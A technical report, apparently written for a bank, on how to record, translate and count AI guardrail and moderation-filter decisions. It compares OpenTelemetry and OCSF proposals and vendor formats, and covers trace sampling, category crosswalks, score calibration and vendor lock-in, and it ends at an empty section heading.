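One question was whether the decision field records the filter's verdict or what the application did with the message. Suppose the bank tries out a stricter threat filter for a month in detection-only mode. The filter returns "deny" 500 times, and the application delivers all 500 messages. If the field records the verdict, someone counting "deny" will report 500 blocks that never happened. If it records the application's action, all 500 decisions become "allow", and the bank can't easily see which messages the filter would have blocked. I don't see how a single field could record both, so a usable convention probably needs two.

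Another dispute arose because the proposal had no "escalate" value for guardrails that pass an action to a person instead of allowing or denying it. Suppose the bank's agent prepares a large transfer, and a check holds it for an employee to approve. Recording "deny" would be wrong if the employee approves the transfer an hour later, and recording "allow" would hide that it needed approval. The employee's answer may also arrive long after the span has ended, so it needs its own record that points back to the check.

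Reviewers also disagreed about severity and scores. Some filters return only one of the two and others return neither, so a format that requires either forces somebody to make up values. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, which defines a finding for the company's JavaScript library, requires a risk category and severity but makes the score optional. To use it with OpenAI's moderation service, the bank would have to decide which scores count as "medium", and readers might then mistake that label for OpenAI's own.

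The argument over "guardian" or "guardrail" matters because the name ends up in every query. Microsoft's library already mixes the two, as the documentation for its `ApplyGuardrailScope` class describes "guardian spans". An analyst who searches for only one of the words could miss records that use the other.

For an auditor, the most important objection is probably that the policy identifiers are too coarse. The bank's "privacy rules, version 5" might contain forty patterns for phone numbers, account numbers and addresses. If the filter keeps masking harmless order numbers, the bank needs to know which pattern is responsible, and the policy's name doesn't show that. Bedrock's automated reasoning findings can identify the rule involved, but a record with only a policy field would lose that information.

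The threshold has no obvious place either. Microsoft's finding has fields for the policy's identifier, name and version, but none for the threshold. An auditor could look up the threshold from the policy version, provided the bank changes the version whenever it changes a threshold and keeps the old settings.

### Two narrower proposals

Pull request 3336 would record the outcome of an evaluation. It grew out of issue 3244, *Proposal*, in which GitHub user slovingu8688-beep argued that investigators and auditors often need proof that a system considered an action and deliberately didn't carry it out. The issue cites the traceability requirements in Article 12 of the EU AI Act. The proposal is to attach a small event to an existing span, without adding a new type of span or changing what the software does.

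If a guardrail stops the bank's agent from making a transfer, the transfer tool never runs and produces no span, so the trace looks the same as one in which the agent never considered a transfer. An `apply_guardrail` span with the decision "deny" would also fill this gap, at least when a guardrail was responsible, so the two proposals overlap a good deal.

Proposal 5098 concentrates on threats to agents. In May 2026, another GitHub user, eeee2345, suggested five fields in *OTEP*: the rule that matched, the ruleset and its version, a severity from low to critical, an action, and an optional identifier for linking related records. Naming the rule addresses the complaint about coarse policies. The possible actions are `allow`, `block`, `warn` and `ask`. The bank's held transfer would fit under `ask`, which means that a person has to approve the action.

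The proposal handles enforcement by defining the action as what actually happened. A filter in trial mode would report `allow`, along with the rule that matched and its severity. This keeps blocks that never happened out of the totals. But a reader who sees `allow` beside a high severity can't tell whether the filter was in trial mode or the operator had decided to let such messages through.

The fields would begin with `agent.` instead of `gen_ai.`, because some guardrails inspect an agent's tool calls without involving a model. They could go on the tool call's existing span, which is simpler than creating a span for every check. If several rules match, each gets its own event or child span. eeee2345 left open whether severity should follow CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities. That scale would suit an attack on the bank's agent better than a customer's threat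 against a branch manager, which exploits no vulnerability.

The proposal lasted less than a day. One commenter asked for named rulesets to be removed so that the convention wouldn't appear to favour any of them. An OpenTelemetry member replied that the project doesn't generally use its formal enhancement procedure for semantic conventions. eeee2345 closed the pull request on 16 May and moved the discussion back to issue 132 in the new repository. The closing comment lists a "matched pattern" in place of the linking identifier, so even the five fields were not settled.

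### What companies already ship

Companies have started recording guardrail interventions without agreeing on a format. OpenTelemetry's rules let companies use their own operation names where no standard name applies, so several incompatible guardrail records can all comply.

Microsoft's format is the closest to pull request 3233. It allows a decision for each finding as well as one for the whole check, so a single check could deny the bank customer's threat, mask the phone number, and record both results. Developers can also record the decision after the span has started and include a written reason.

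NVIDIA calls each guardrail a "rail" in its open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes a span for the whole request, with spans beneath it for each rail, for the actions the rail takes and for calls to a model. Microsoft's arrangement is nearly the reverse, with the guardrail beneath the model call. A query for guardrails under model calls would therefore find Microsoft's but miss NVIDIA's.

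The toolkit's default engine writes a log during the request and rebuilds the spans from it afterwards. If the program crashes partway through, there might be no spans to show which rail was running. A newer engine creates spans while the request runs, but NVIDIA still labels it experimental.

OpenInference, a set of tracing conventions from the monitoring company Arize AI, has a span type called `GUARDRAIL`. *GUARDRAIL Spans*, a guide to the format, describes it as a way to record safety and policy checks, such as content moderation and the detection of personal data. The only required attribute is the span type itself, so a trace can show that a guardrail ran without recording the result. Arize AI's *Python auto-instrumentation library for LLM applications implemented with Guardrails* shows how to produce traces from Guardrails AI, a separate open-source toolkit, and send them to any OpenTelemetry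 collector, which receives and forwards telemetry.

The security company Mend uses the operation name `guardrail.check`, and its sample shows a prompt injection check taking 4 milliseconds of a 320-millisecond model call. The sample also lists `mend` as the provider. If the bank counted model calls by provider without filtering by operation, Mend would appear to be a model supplier.

*security* (2026), a small library for the Go programming language, records the action as pass, block or redact, and has a separate `shadow_mode` field for filters that are only on trial. If the bank copied these two fields, it could count the 500 trial verdicts without mistaking them for real blocks.

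| | What gets a record | Verdict or action | What identifies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request 3233 | A span for each check, an event for each finding | Decision | Policy |
| Proposal 5098 | Fields on an existing span, or an event or span for each detection | `allow`, `block`, `warn` or `ask` | Rule, ruleset and version |
| Microsoft | A span for each check, with findings | A decision for the check and optionally for each finding | Policy identifier, name and version, all optional |
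| NVIDIA | A span for each rail | `rail.stop` and `rail.decisions` | `rail.name` |
| OpenInference | A span of type `GUARDRAIL` | Not required | Not required |
| *security* | Fields on traces and events | `pass`, `block` or `redact`, plus `shadow_mode` | `ai.security.validator` |

### The security alternative

AWS, Splunk and others launched OCSF in 2022 because security teams were spending so much time translating alerts between products' formats. Every OCSF record belongs to an event class, which sets the record's required fields. Logins have one class, for instance, and API calls have another. The Detection Finding class is for alerts, and it suits the bank's blocked threat best.

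In OCSF, a profile is an optional group of fields that can be added to an event class. The security control profile adds an action, such as allowed, denied, observed or modified, and a disposition, such as blocked or quarantined. Version 1.8.0 (March 2026) added an `ai_operation` profile for events that involve AI. A profile only adds context to existing classes, so OCSF users still have to agree on which class to use for guardrail decisions. If one bank chose Detection Finding and another chose API Activity, their records would both be valid but hard to compare.

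Leaving out the time, the model and other routine fields, the threat might look like this:

```json
{
  "class_uid": 2004,
  "activity_id": 1,
  "severity_id": 3,
  "action_id": 2,
  "disposition_id": 2,
  "finding_info": {
    "uid": "check-8841",
    "title": "Threat of violence in a customer's message",
    "analytic": {"name": "Threat filter", "version": "7"}
  },
  "metadata": {
    "version": "1.8.0",
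    "correlation_uid": "trace-5c20"
  },
  "unmapped": {"threshold": "medium"}
}
```

The numbers are codes. Class 2004 is Detection Finding, severity 3 is medium, and the next two mean "denied" and "blocked". The `analytic` field identifies the rule or method that produced the finding, which is more information than a policy name would give. The `unmapped` field holds data that the schema has no field for, in this case the threshold.

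OCSF's "observed" action describes a filter being tested better than the `allow` in proposal 5098, because it means that the control monitored the activity without allowing or denying it. But it doesn't show what the filter would have done, so the bank would still have to record that elsewhere.

Severity is harder to carry over because security staff usually treat an alert's severity as a guide to how quickly to respond. Azure's "medium" describes how violent a text is, and a blocked text may need no response at all. If the bank copied the value across, messages from angry customers could fill the security team's queue on a busy day.

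Some guardrail results already reach security teams through Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, which raises findings from Bedrock guardrails. These findings are useful for spotting someone attacking the bank's chatbot, but they are alerts, so they can't replace the record of each check. GuardDuty's severity rating also reflects the potential risk to the customer's AWS environment, not the harm in a message.

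### Feeding both from one record

OpenTelemetry is better suited to carrying the full record. It can hold the checks that passed, the order in which they ran and the events around them, which an investigator would want. Suppliers are also adding support for it. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that sends traces from its API and agents to customers' monitoring tools. However, each vendor still uses its own guardrail fields, and Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) found no date for stabilising the wider conventions as of May.

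OCSF has numbered releases, and security teams already have software that collects its alerts and assigns them to people. It is a natural choice for prompt attacks, stolen accounts and threats against staff, but a poor fit for other results. An answer that disagrees with its source document is a quality problem, and a masked phone number usually means only that the filter worked as intended. Sending a Detection Finding for every message that passed would also make little sense.

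The bank doesn't have to choose one. It can write its own small record as soon as the provider's response arrives, and produce both formats from that. The mapping could look like this:

| Bank's record | OpenTelemetry | OCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the check | The bank's own field | Finding identifier |
| Request | Trace identifier | Correlation identifier |
| Verdict | Decision, as in pull request 3233 | `unmapped` |
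| Enforcement | The bank's own field | Action and disposition |
| Category | Finding | Finding title or type |
| Severity of the text | Finding | `unmapped`, with a separate severity for the alert |
| Threshold | The bank's own field | `unmapped` |
| Rule and version | Policy, plus the bank's own field for the rule | `analytic` |

Wang recommends keeping the standard fields and adding private ones, so that general-purpose tools can still read part of the record. The bank should give its private fields a distinct prefix, such as `bank.guardrail.`. If it used `gen_ai.` and OpenTelemetry later defined a field with the same name differently, that name would mean different things in old and new records.

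All checks would go to OpenTelemetry, and those that need a security response would also go to OCSF. The check's identifier has to appear in both, or someone who combined the two collections would count the same threat twice. The bank should also keep the provider's original values, except the phone number, so that it can correct mapping mistakes later.

### How sampling loses the blocks

Traces are expensive to store, so companies often keep only a sample. Sampling can ruin a guardrail record, though it does little harm when engineers want to know how fast a service is, since 1% of a million requests is plenty.

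Suppose the bank's chatbot handles a million requests in a month, and guardrails block 2,000 of them. If the bank keeps a random 1% of traces, it stores about 10,000, of which about 20 contain a block, and loses the traces of the other 1,980 or so. When the branch manager asks what happened to the customer's threat, there is a 99% chance that the trace no longer exists.

The estimated total is a little more reliable. Multiplying the number of sampled blocks by 100 gives the right answer on average, but chance will usually put that number anywhere from about 11 to 29, instead of exactly 20, so the estimate could be 1,100 or 2,900. A real rise from 2,000 blocks to 2,800 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Estimates for rare categories are less reliable. If 50 of the 2,000 blocks concerned self-harm, there would be about a 60% chance that the sample included none of them and the report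 showed zero.

Head sampling, the common method, can't selectively keep more of the blocks because it decides whether to keep a trace at the start of the request. Guardrail spans are normally kept or dropped with the trace they belong to. Holloran notes that samplers use the fields set when a span is created, such as the operation and the provider. The guardrail hasn't run at that point, so there is no verdict to use. Microsoft's option to add a decision later doesn't help, because the sampler has already made its choice.

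Tail sampling happens after the request has finished, so the bank could keep every trace with an intervention or a failed check, and 1% of the rest. With 2,000 blocks and, for simplicity, no other interventions or failures, the bank would keep 2,000 blocked traces and 9,980 ordinary ones, or 11,980 in total. This takes about a fifth more storage than the random sample but keeps every block.

But blocks now make up 16.7% of the stored traces, when the true block rate is 0.2%. To get the right figure, the bank has to count each ordinary trace as 100 requests and each blocked one as a single request, which brings the total back to a million. The bank should therefore store each trace's sampling rate with it. Otherwise, an auditor might conclude that the chatbot blocked one request in six.

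Tail sampling also requires a collector to hold all the spans of a request in memory until it can decide whether to keep them, and spans from different services have to reach the same collector. An approval that comes an hour later will probably arrive too late to affect that decision. If the application or a gateway has already applied head sampling, the collector receives only the 1% that got through, so its rule for keeping every block applies to only about 20 blocks.

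For these reasons, the bank shouldn't rely on traces alone. It can also keep a running count of every check, broken down by verdict, enforcement, category and filter version. OpenTelemetry calls such counts metrics, and sampling doesn't affect them if the application adds to them directly. A count calculated from traces that have already been sampled will be wrong. The running count gives the bank an exact block rate, although it can't show what happened in any one case.

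For that, the bank can write each intervention to a separate log, with the trace identifier, and exempt that log from sampling. Two thousand short records a month take up very little space. OpenTelemetry events can be attached to a span or sent separately as log records. A finding event attached to a span would be lost if a sampler dropped the span.

The 9,980 ordinary traces are still worth keeping because an auditor can search them for threats the filter missed. The sample is small for that purpose too. If the filter missed 500 threats among the million requests, the sample would contain only about five of them.

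## Translating categories, severities and scores between filters

A finding that reads "violence, medium" can be valid in either standard and still be impossible to interpret without knowing which filter produced it. In Azure, it means that the text is moderately violent, while in Bedrock it means that the filter has medium confidence that the text is violent. A bank that uses both has to translate the results before adding them together, and some categories in one filter have no equivalent in the other.

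### Where the customer's threat ends up

Microsoft puts the bank customer's threat under violence. AWS does too, since its *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines violence to include threats to injure a person. OpenAI's closest category is `harassment/threatening`, but the message might also trigger `violence`.

The bank could translate all three into a hazard taxonomy, a list of kinds of harmful content with a definition for each. The best-known shared taxonomy belongs to AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks from MLCommons, an independent organisation with members from industry and universities. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes version 1.1, which has 12 hazard categories. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) dates that version to February 2025, and it still appears to be the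 current one.

AILuminate lists threats and intimidation under nonviolent crimes, alongside fraud and theft, so a direct translation would move a threat of violence from "violence" to "nonviolent crimes". AILuminate also classifies a chatbot's answers, whereas this threat came from a customer. If the chatbot replied calmly, its answer would not count as a violation. The bank can still use the category names for prompts, but it should then record whether each finding concerns a prompt or an answer.

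Even companies that adopt AILuminate's taxonomy may describe its categories differently. The software company Akka tags its safety rules with these categories, but its *Hazard reference* includes defamation in the summary of nonviolent crimes, while AILuminate has a separate category for defamation.

### A crosswalk for five kinds of finding

The crosswalk below covers three vendors and AILuminate. "Split" means one category matches several, "partial" means a category covers only some of the same content, and "none" means there is no match.

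| | Azure | Bedrock | OpenAI moderation | AILuminate v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violence | Split: violence, misconduct | Split: `violence`, `violence/graphic`, `harassment/threatening`, `hate/threatening`, `illicit/violent` | Split: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, indiscriminate weapons |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | None | Split: `self-harm`, `self-harm/intent`, `self-harm/instructions` | Suicide and self-harm |
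| Hate | Hate and fairness | Split: hate, insults | Split: `hate`, `hate/threatening`, `harassment` | Partial: hate |
| Personal data | Partial: optional detector for answers | Split: one type for each kind of data | None | Partial: privacy |
| Prompt injection | User prompt injection attack | Prompt attack | None | None |

The violence row is split because the vendors classify requests for help with violence differently. Microsoft counts a request for instructions on hurting someone as violence. AWS's definition of misconduct includes seeking information about committing a crime, so AWS could classify the same request as misconduct instead.

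Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid" as an example of low-severity hate. AWS reserves its hate category for attacks on a person's identity, such as their race or religion, and would classify this as an insult. OpenAI would probably classify it as harassment. AILuminate has no category for it, because its hate category covers only sensitive personal characteristics. A bank that moved from Azure to Bedrock might therefore report a fall in hate only because customers' insults were now counted in a different category.

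None of the Bedrock content categories listed in AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* covers self-harm. The bank could write its own forbidden topic for self-harm, but until it does, its report should say "not checked" rather than "0".

Bedrock treats the customer's phone number as personal data, but the number probably wouldn't fall under AILuminate's privacy category because the customer volunteered it. That category covers answers that reveal sensitive, non-public information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security.

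Prompt injection fits badly for another reason. It is a method, while the other four rows describe content. MLCommons' draft benchmark for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) keeps the same 12 hazards and adds attacks to the prompts. A common record could similarly have one field for the harm someone wanted and another for the technique. A customer's attempt to trick the chatbot into explaining card fraud would then be recorded in both fields.

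If the bank's crosswalk translates OpenAI's `self-harm/intent` and `self-harm/instructions` into Azure's "self-harm", the bank can't recover the difference afterwards, which is another reason to keep the vendor's original values. The bank also needs a counting rule, because a single message can fall into several categories at AWS, while AILuminate assigns each test prompt to exactly one. The safest rule is to count each blocked message once and report the categories separately, with a note that the category counts may add up to more than the total number of blocked messages.

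*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets under one taxonomy, first with 19 categories and then with 15. Converting the old labels directly introduced "mismatch and noise", so the researchers relabelled all the texts. Three language models labelled each text independently, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on whether the text was unsafe and on its categories. The models agreed on 20,133 texts, and human experts decided the rest. The bank could relabel a few thousand of its own messages in the same way, if it had kept their text.

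*UniGuard* (2026) compares guardrail models by reducing their category labels to "safe" and "unsafe". This allows a comparison, but it's of little use to a bank that wants to know whether self-harm messages are increasing.

Wider adoption of the AILuminate taxonomy would help with some of this. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, follows it but notes that many organisations still use their own definitions. They may have good reasons. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the right categories depend on the company, the product and the particular use, and proposes a guardrail model that can apply any taxonomy it is given. The bank could use such a model to classify the same messages under both its own categories and a shared set.

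### Severity, confidence and probability

Severity and confidence can rank the same messages in opposite orders. Suppose one customer sends a mild but unmistakable insult, and another sends an ambiguous message that might be about planning an attack. A filter that reports confidence could return "high" for the insult and "low" for the possible attack, while a filter that reports severity could return the reverse. If the bank copied both filters' ratings into one field called `severity`, results from the confidence filter would rank the insult above the possible attack.

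Azure and Amazon Bedrock also use "low" in nearly opposite ways. On Azure, a "low" threshold is the strictest. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "low" strength is Bedrock's weakest setting other than none, and it blocks only content that the filter classifies with high confidence. Two teams told to set their filters to "low" would therefore end up with nearly opposite policies if one used Azure and the other used Bedrock.

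Severity doesn't measure how much danger a person is in. In Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm text, someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide asks for advice. The default threshold lets this message through, which is reasonable if the chatbot responds well. But a bank that used severity to decide which customers to contact would put this person near the bottom of the list.

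Scores between 0 and 1 look easier to compare, but they are usually confidence scores and not calibrated probabilities. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the filter is right. Out of 100 messages with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be real violations. Researchers often measure the gap with the expected calibration error. They sort a filter's predictions into bands by confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct predictions, and average the differences, giving larger bands more weight:

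```text
error = sum over bands of
        (predictions in band / all predictions)
        × |share correct − average confidence|
```

Suppose a filter makes 1,000 predictions. In 800 of them its average confidence is 95%, but only 85% are correct. In the other 200, both figures are 60%. The error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration error of nine open guardrail models on 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, 14.4%, but its error on individual datasets ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%. Several of the models gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. WildGuard classified prompts written to defeat safety measures well, with an F1 score of 92.8 out of 100, but its calibration error on them was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues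 left out commercial services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

Newer models have improved somewhat. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 8.75% for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, but it used different test data, so the two results aren't directly comparable. It also finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, among the best classifiers it tested, have less reliable confidence scores.

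It isn't clear whether OpenAI's scores are probabilities. OpenAI calls them confidence scores. A user in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes an older version of OpenAI's documentation, which said the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". But Mozilla.ai's guide *OpenAI Moderation* now describes them as calibrated probabilities.

Even within OpenAI's service, a score of 0.8 may be a less reliable sign of a violation in one category than in another. OpenAI publishes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for each category, which summarises how well the scores separate violations from other text across all thresholds. A perfect filter would get 1. The AUPRC is 0.950 for `sexual` but 0.637 for `harassment/threatening`, the category that best fits the bank customer's threat and the lowest of the 13. The test data may explain part of the difference,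 since AUPRC tends to be lower when violations are rarer.

A calibrated score can also stop being calibrated when the traffic changes. Suppose half the messages in a filter's test data are violations, and 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are violations, or four for every harmless message. If only one in 1,000 of the bank's messages is a violation, and the filter scores each kind of message as it did before, there will be four violations for every 999 harmless messages at that score. Only about 0.4% of the messages scored at 0.8 will then be violations.

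A 0.8 from one filter and a 0.8 from another can't be compared directly, because the filters apply different policies, may be overconfident to different degrees, and may be calibrated for different traffic. A bank that uses both filters can make their scores comparable by having people label a few hundred of its own messages at each score level. It might find that 60% of the messages one filter scores near 0.8 are violations, compared with 15% for the other, and it could then use those percentages in place of the scores. It would have to repeat the labeling whenever a vendor changed its classifier.

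### The same text through several filters

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using four datasets of hateful and harmless text. The services defined their categories differently and sometimes left them undefined, so the researchers picked the categories closest to each dataset's definition and used the highest score among them.

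One dataset had 50,000 online comments, half of them hateful. The last column below follows from the two error rates.

| | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 24,850 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 23,075 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 22,875 |
| Perspective (Google) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 20,600 |
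| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39,150 |

One of Google's two services flagged almost twice as many comments as the other, given the same set. Similar totals are just as misleading. Amazon's and Microsoft's were within 8% of each other even though Microsoft's service made three times as many mistakes, because the comments it wrongly flagged largely offset the hateful ones it missed.

The results also depended on the kind of text. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, which avoids slurs, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts. Its scores still ranked hateful texts above harmless ones about 83% of the time, so the threshold probably caused many of the misses. Google Natural Language flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people in the same dataset, although half of them were harmless. With such a filter, a rise in texts flagged as hate could just mean that more texts mentioned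 Jewish people.

These are older services, not the guardrail products described earlier, so their exact error rates shouldn't be applied to Azure's current filters or to Bedrock. More recently, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested current products from several providers. It ran Azure AI Content Safety, Google's Model Armor, OpenAI's moderation service and Lakera Guard on the same prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of 600 examples from existing English benchmarks.

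All four filters scored lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, by 5.5 to 9.8 points of AUPRC on a scale of 0 to 100. Lakera led Azure in English, by 82.4 to 80.0, but Azure led in the other languages, by 74.5 to 72.6. A bank with many Tamil-speaking customers could therefore choose the wrong filter if it relied on English results. Microsoft has specifically trained and tested its text filters on eight languages, none of them from Southeast Asia.

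To calculate these scores, Tasawong and colleagues had to convert labels such as "low" and "high" into numbers. This is fairly harmless for AUPRC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Averaging the numbers would be a mistake, because there is no evidence that "medium" is halfway between "low" and "high". The study also found that two open models had their best F1 scores with a threshold of around 0.1, well below the usual 0.5.

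Some messages have no agreed correct label. The study's annotators disagreed about criticism of the Thai royal family, for example, and the study labelled such cases "sensitive". It then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. A different rule would have given the same filters different error rates. The three open models whose scores the study examined usually rated sensitive content as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so their scores didn't reflect the disagreement either.

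### Two filters and a million requests

Suppose the bank runs two filters on the same million requests, of which 1,000 are true violations. Filter A catches 90% of the violations and wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests. Filter B catches 70% and wrongly blocks 0.1%.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked | 900 | 700 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Total blocks | 10,890 | 1,699 |
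| Share of blocks that are correct | 8% | 41% |
| Violations missed | 100 | 300 |

A's total is more than six times B's on the same traffic. A stops 200 more violations but wrongly blocks 8,991 more requests, or about 45 for each extra violation. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that A's customers were more dangerous, or that A was far better at protecting the bank. The extra wrongful blocks might be worth accepting to stop threats against staff, but hardly to stop swearing.

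A's total is also a poor warning signal. If violations doubled to 2,000, A's blocks would rise by only 8%, to 11,780, because most of them are mistakes, while B's would rise by 41%, to 2,398.

If the bank knows both error rates, it can work backwards from either total to the number of violations:

```text
violations = (blocks − requests × wrong-block rate)
             / (catch rate − wrong-block rate)

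Filter A:  (10,890 − 10,000) / (0.90 − 0.01)  = 1,000
Filter B:  (1,699 − 1,000)   / (0.70 − 0.001) = 1,000
```

The two totals now agree, which is the best argument for publishing test results alongside counts. But A's corrected total is very sensitive to errors in its wrong-block rate. If the true rate was 1% and the bank believed it was 0.9%, it would estimate 2,121 violations. If it believed the rate was 1.1%, the estimate would be below zero. Even a test with 10,000 harmless messages would typically be off by about a tenth of a percentage point through chance alone, so it couldn't measure the rate precisely enough. B's total is easier to correct, because an error in its wrong-block rate of a tenth of its value changes the estimate to about 860 or 1,140.

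### What has to travel with a count

The example shows why a count needs a denominator. 1,699 blocks would be about 0.17% of a million requests but 3.4% of 50,000. The denominator also needs a unit, such as prompts or answers, and should exclude requests where the check failed to run.

The report has to include the threshold because A and B could be the same filter with two different settings. The policy version matters because error rates apply only to the version tested, so the report should give the versions of both the vendor's classifier and the bank's own settings.

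The language mix can change a count even if nothing else does. Suppose Filter B catches 70% of violations in English but only 40% in Tamil. If half of the 1,000 violations were in Tamil rather than all in English, B would catch 550 instead of 700, and its total would fall from 1,699 to 1,549. The bank's report would show a 9% improvement even though customers were behaving no better and the filter was missing more violations.

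Finally, the count should come with results from a test set also used to evaluate other filters, with separate figures for violations caught and harmless messages blocked. A single safety score isn't enough. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests guardrails on several kinds of media, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 80.3 for safety but 34.5 for utility because it flagged so many harmless requests. Results for prompts and answers should also be separate. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a widely used open model, misclassified more than 99% of cases in which a harmless prompt had led to a harmful answer.

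With invented values, the smallest useful report for Filter B might look like this:

```text
blocked       1,699 prompts
checked       1,000,000 prompts, excluding failed checks
threshold     medium severity and above
version       vendor classifier 2026-09, bank policy 7
languages     94% English, 4% Tamil, 2% other
shared test   prompt set 3, same languages
              caught 3,500 of 5,000 violations
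              blocked 100 of 100,000 harmless prompts
```

The last field is the hardest to fill in. AILuminate is the obvious candidate for a shared test, but MLCommons benchmarks guardrails only as part of a complete chatbot. Its prompts are all designed to elicit harmful answers, so they could be used to measure how many violations a filter catches but not how many harmless messages it blocks. MLCommons also keeps its official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, and a shared test for guardrails would probably need to do the same. In the meantime, the bank could run AILuminate's practice prompts through its filters and add harmless messages, including some that sound violent, such as a customer asking how to kill a standing order.

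## Avoiding dependence on one vendor's measure of safety

The bank may have to replace a filter even if it is happy with it. Perspective, one of the five services in the comparison of hateful comments above, closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, offers no direct help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counted 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to help evaluate their models. Nobody will be able to repeat those measurements after the closure.

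### Four kinds of lock-in

Suppose the bank has used Azure's filter for three years and is moving to Bedrock's. Its dependence on Azure is easiest to undo in its stored data. The bank saved each response as it arrived because that took almost no effort, so its old records use Microsoft's field names and severity levels. Anyone who wants every blocked threat from before and after the move has to write two queries and read two sets of documentation. The bank can convert the old records later, but it can't recover a threshold that nobody recorded.

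Dashboards and alerts are riskier because they can fail silently. An alert might go to the security team whenever the log contains Azure's error code `content_filter`. Bedrock doesn't use that code, so after a move to Bedrock the alert never goes off and the dashboard shows zero threats. *Agent threat detection semantic conventions*, the text of proposal 5098, cites this kind of breakage as a main reason for shared field names. OpenTelemetry would reduce the work of switching, but Wang calls portability "directional, not automatic", since queries and private fields still differ. The bank could catch silent failures by sending a test threat through the chatbot every day and checking that the alert goes off.

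The third kind is in the bank's policies. Over three years, staff have adjusted Azure's thresholds and added exceptions for phrases such as "kill a standing order". Those settings compensate for the particular mistakes of Azure's filter. With Bedrock, some exceptions will be unnecessary and others may let real threats through, and the bank may find out only from complaints. Perspective's users face a bigger change. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, are steering users of its Perspective plugin towards a general language-model tool that has no obvious equivalent to a cut-off of 0.7 on Perspective's scale.

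A safety target that uses one vendor's categories is the hardest form of dependence to escape. The bank's board might have decided that Azure should rate no more than one answer in 10,000 as violent at medium severity or above. Without Azure, the bank can't check whether it is meeting that target. The target may also have been wrong from the start. For example, researchers used Perspective's toxicity score to study political incivility. But Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of Congress in which the score's F1 against human judgments never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold.

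This last kind of lock-in can cause trouble even if the bank never switches. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A company could have met a toxicity target that year without changing its own system. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed.

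Hartmann and colleagues argue that OpenAI's moderation service recreates this dependence, because the model behind `omni-moderation-latest` may change. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI also offers a dated version, though it could retire that too. The board would do better to define its target in its own words, such as the share of randomly sampled answers in which staff find a threat. The target would also have to be one that a sample can measure, because staff would have to read tens of thousands of answers to verify a rate as low as one in 10,000.

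### What switching costs

No study seems to have measured what it costs to switch guardrails. The nearest evidence comes from cloud computing. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition in that market was not working well. TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* reports the CMA's finding that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. The CMA blamed charges for moving data out of a cloud and the difficulty of making different clouds work together. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies have since dropped the charges for customers who leave, but the CMA still sees barriers and plans another update in spring 2027.

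The 1% figure doesn't apply to guardrails. Guardrail records are small, so moving them costs little, and the bank can replace a separate guardrail service by changing one call in its software. A filter built into a model platform is harder to leave, because the bank may have to change models as well. Low switching rates may also mean that customers are satisfied. In a survey about monitoring software, CNCF's *The tools are ready so why are most cloud native teams still* (2026) found that 81% of teams were satisfied with their setup, yet 63% were open to switching. The survey figures measure attitudes, so they don't show what a move would cost.

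In *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026), the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching somewhat. For guardrails, they should help with stored data and dashboards, where most of the work is renaming fields and rewriting queries. They will probably help less with policies and targets, because people at the bank still have to decide what to block.

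### When a filter grades itself

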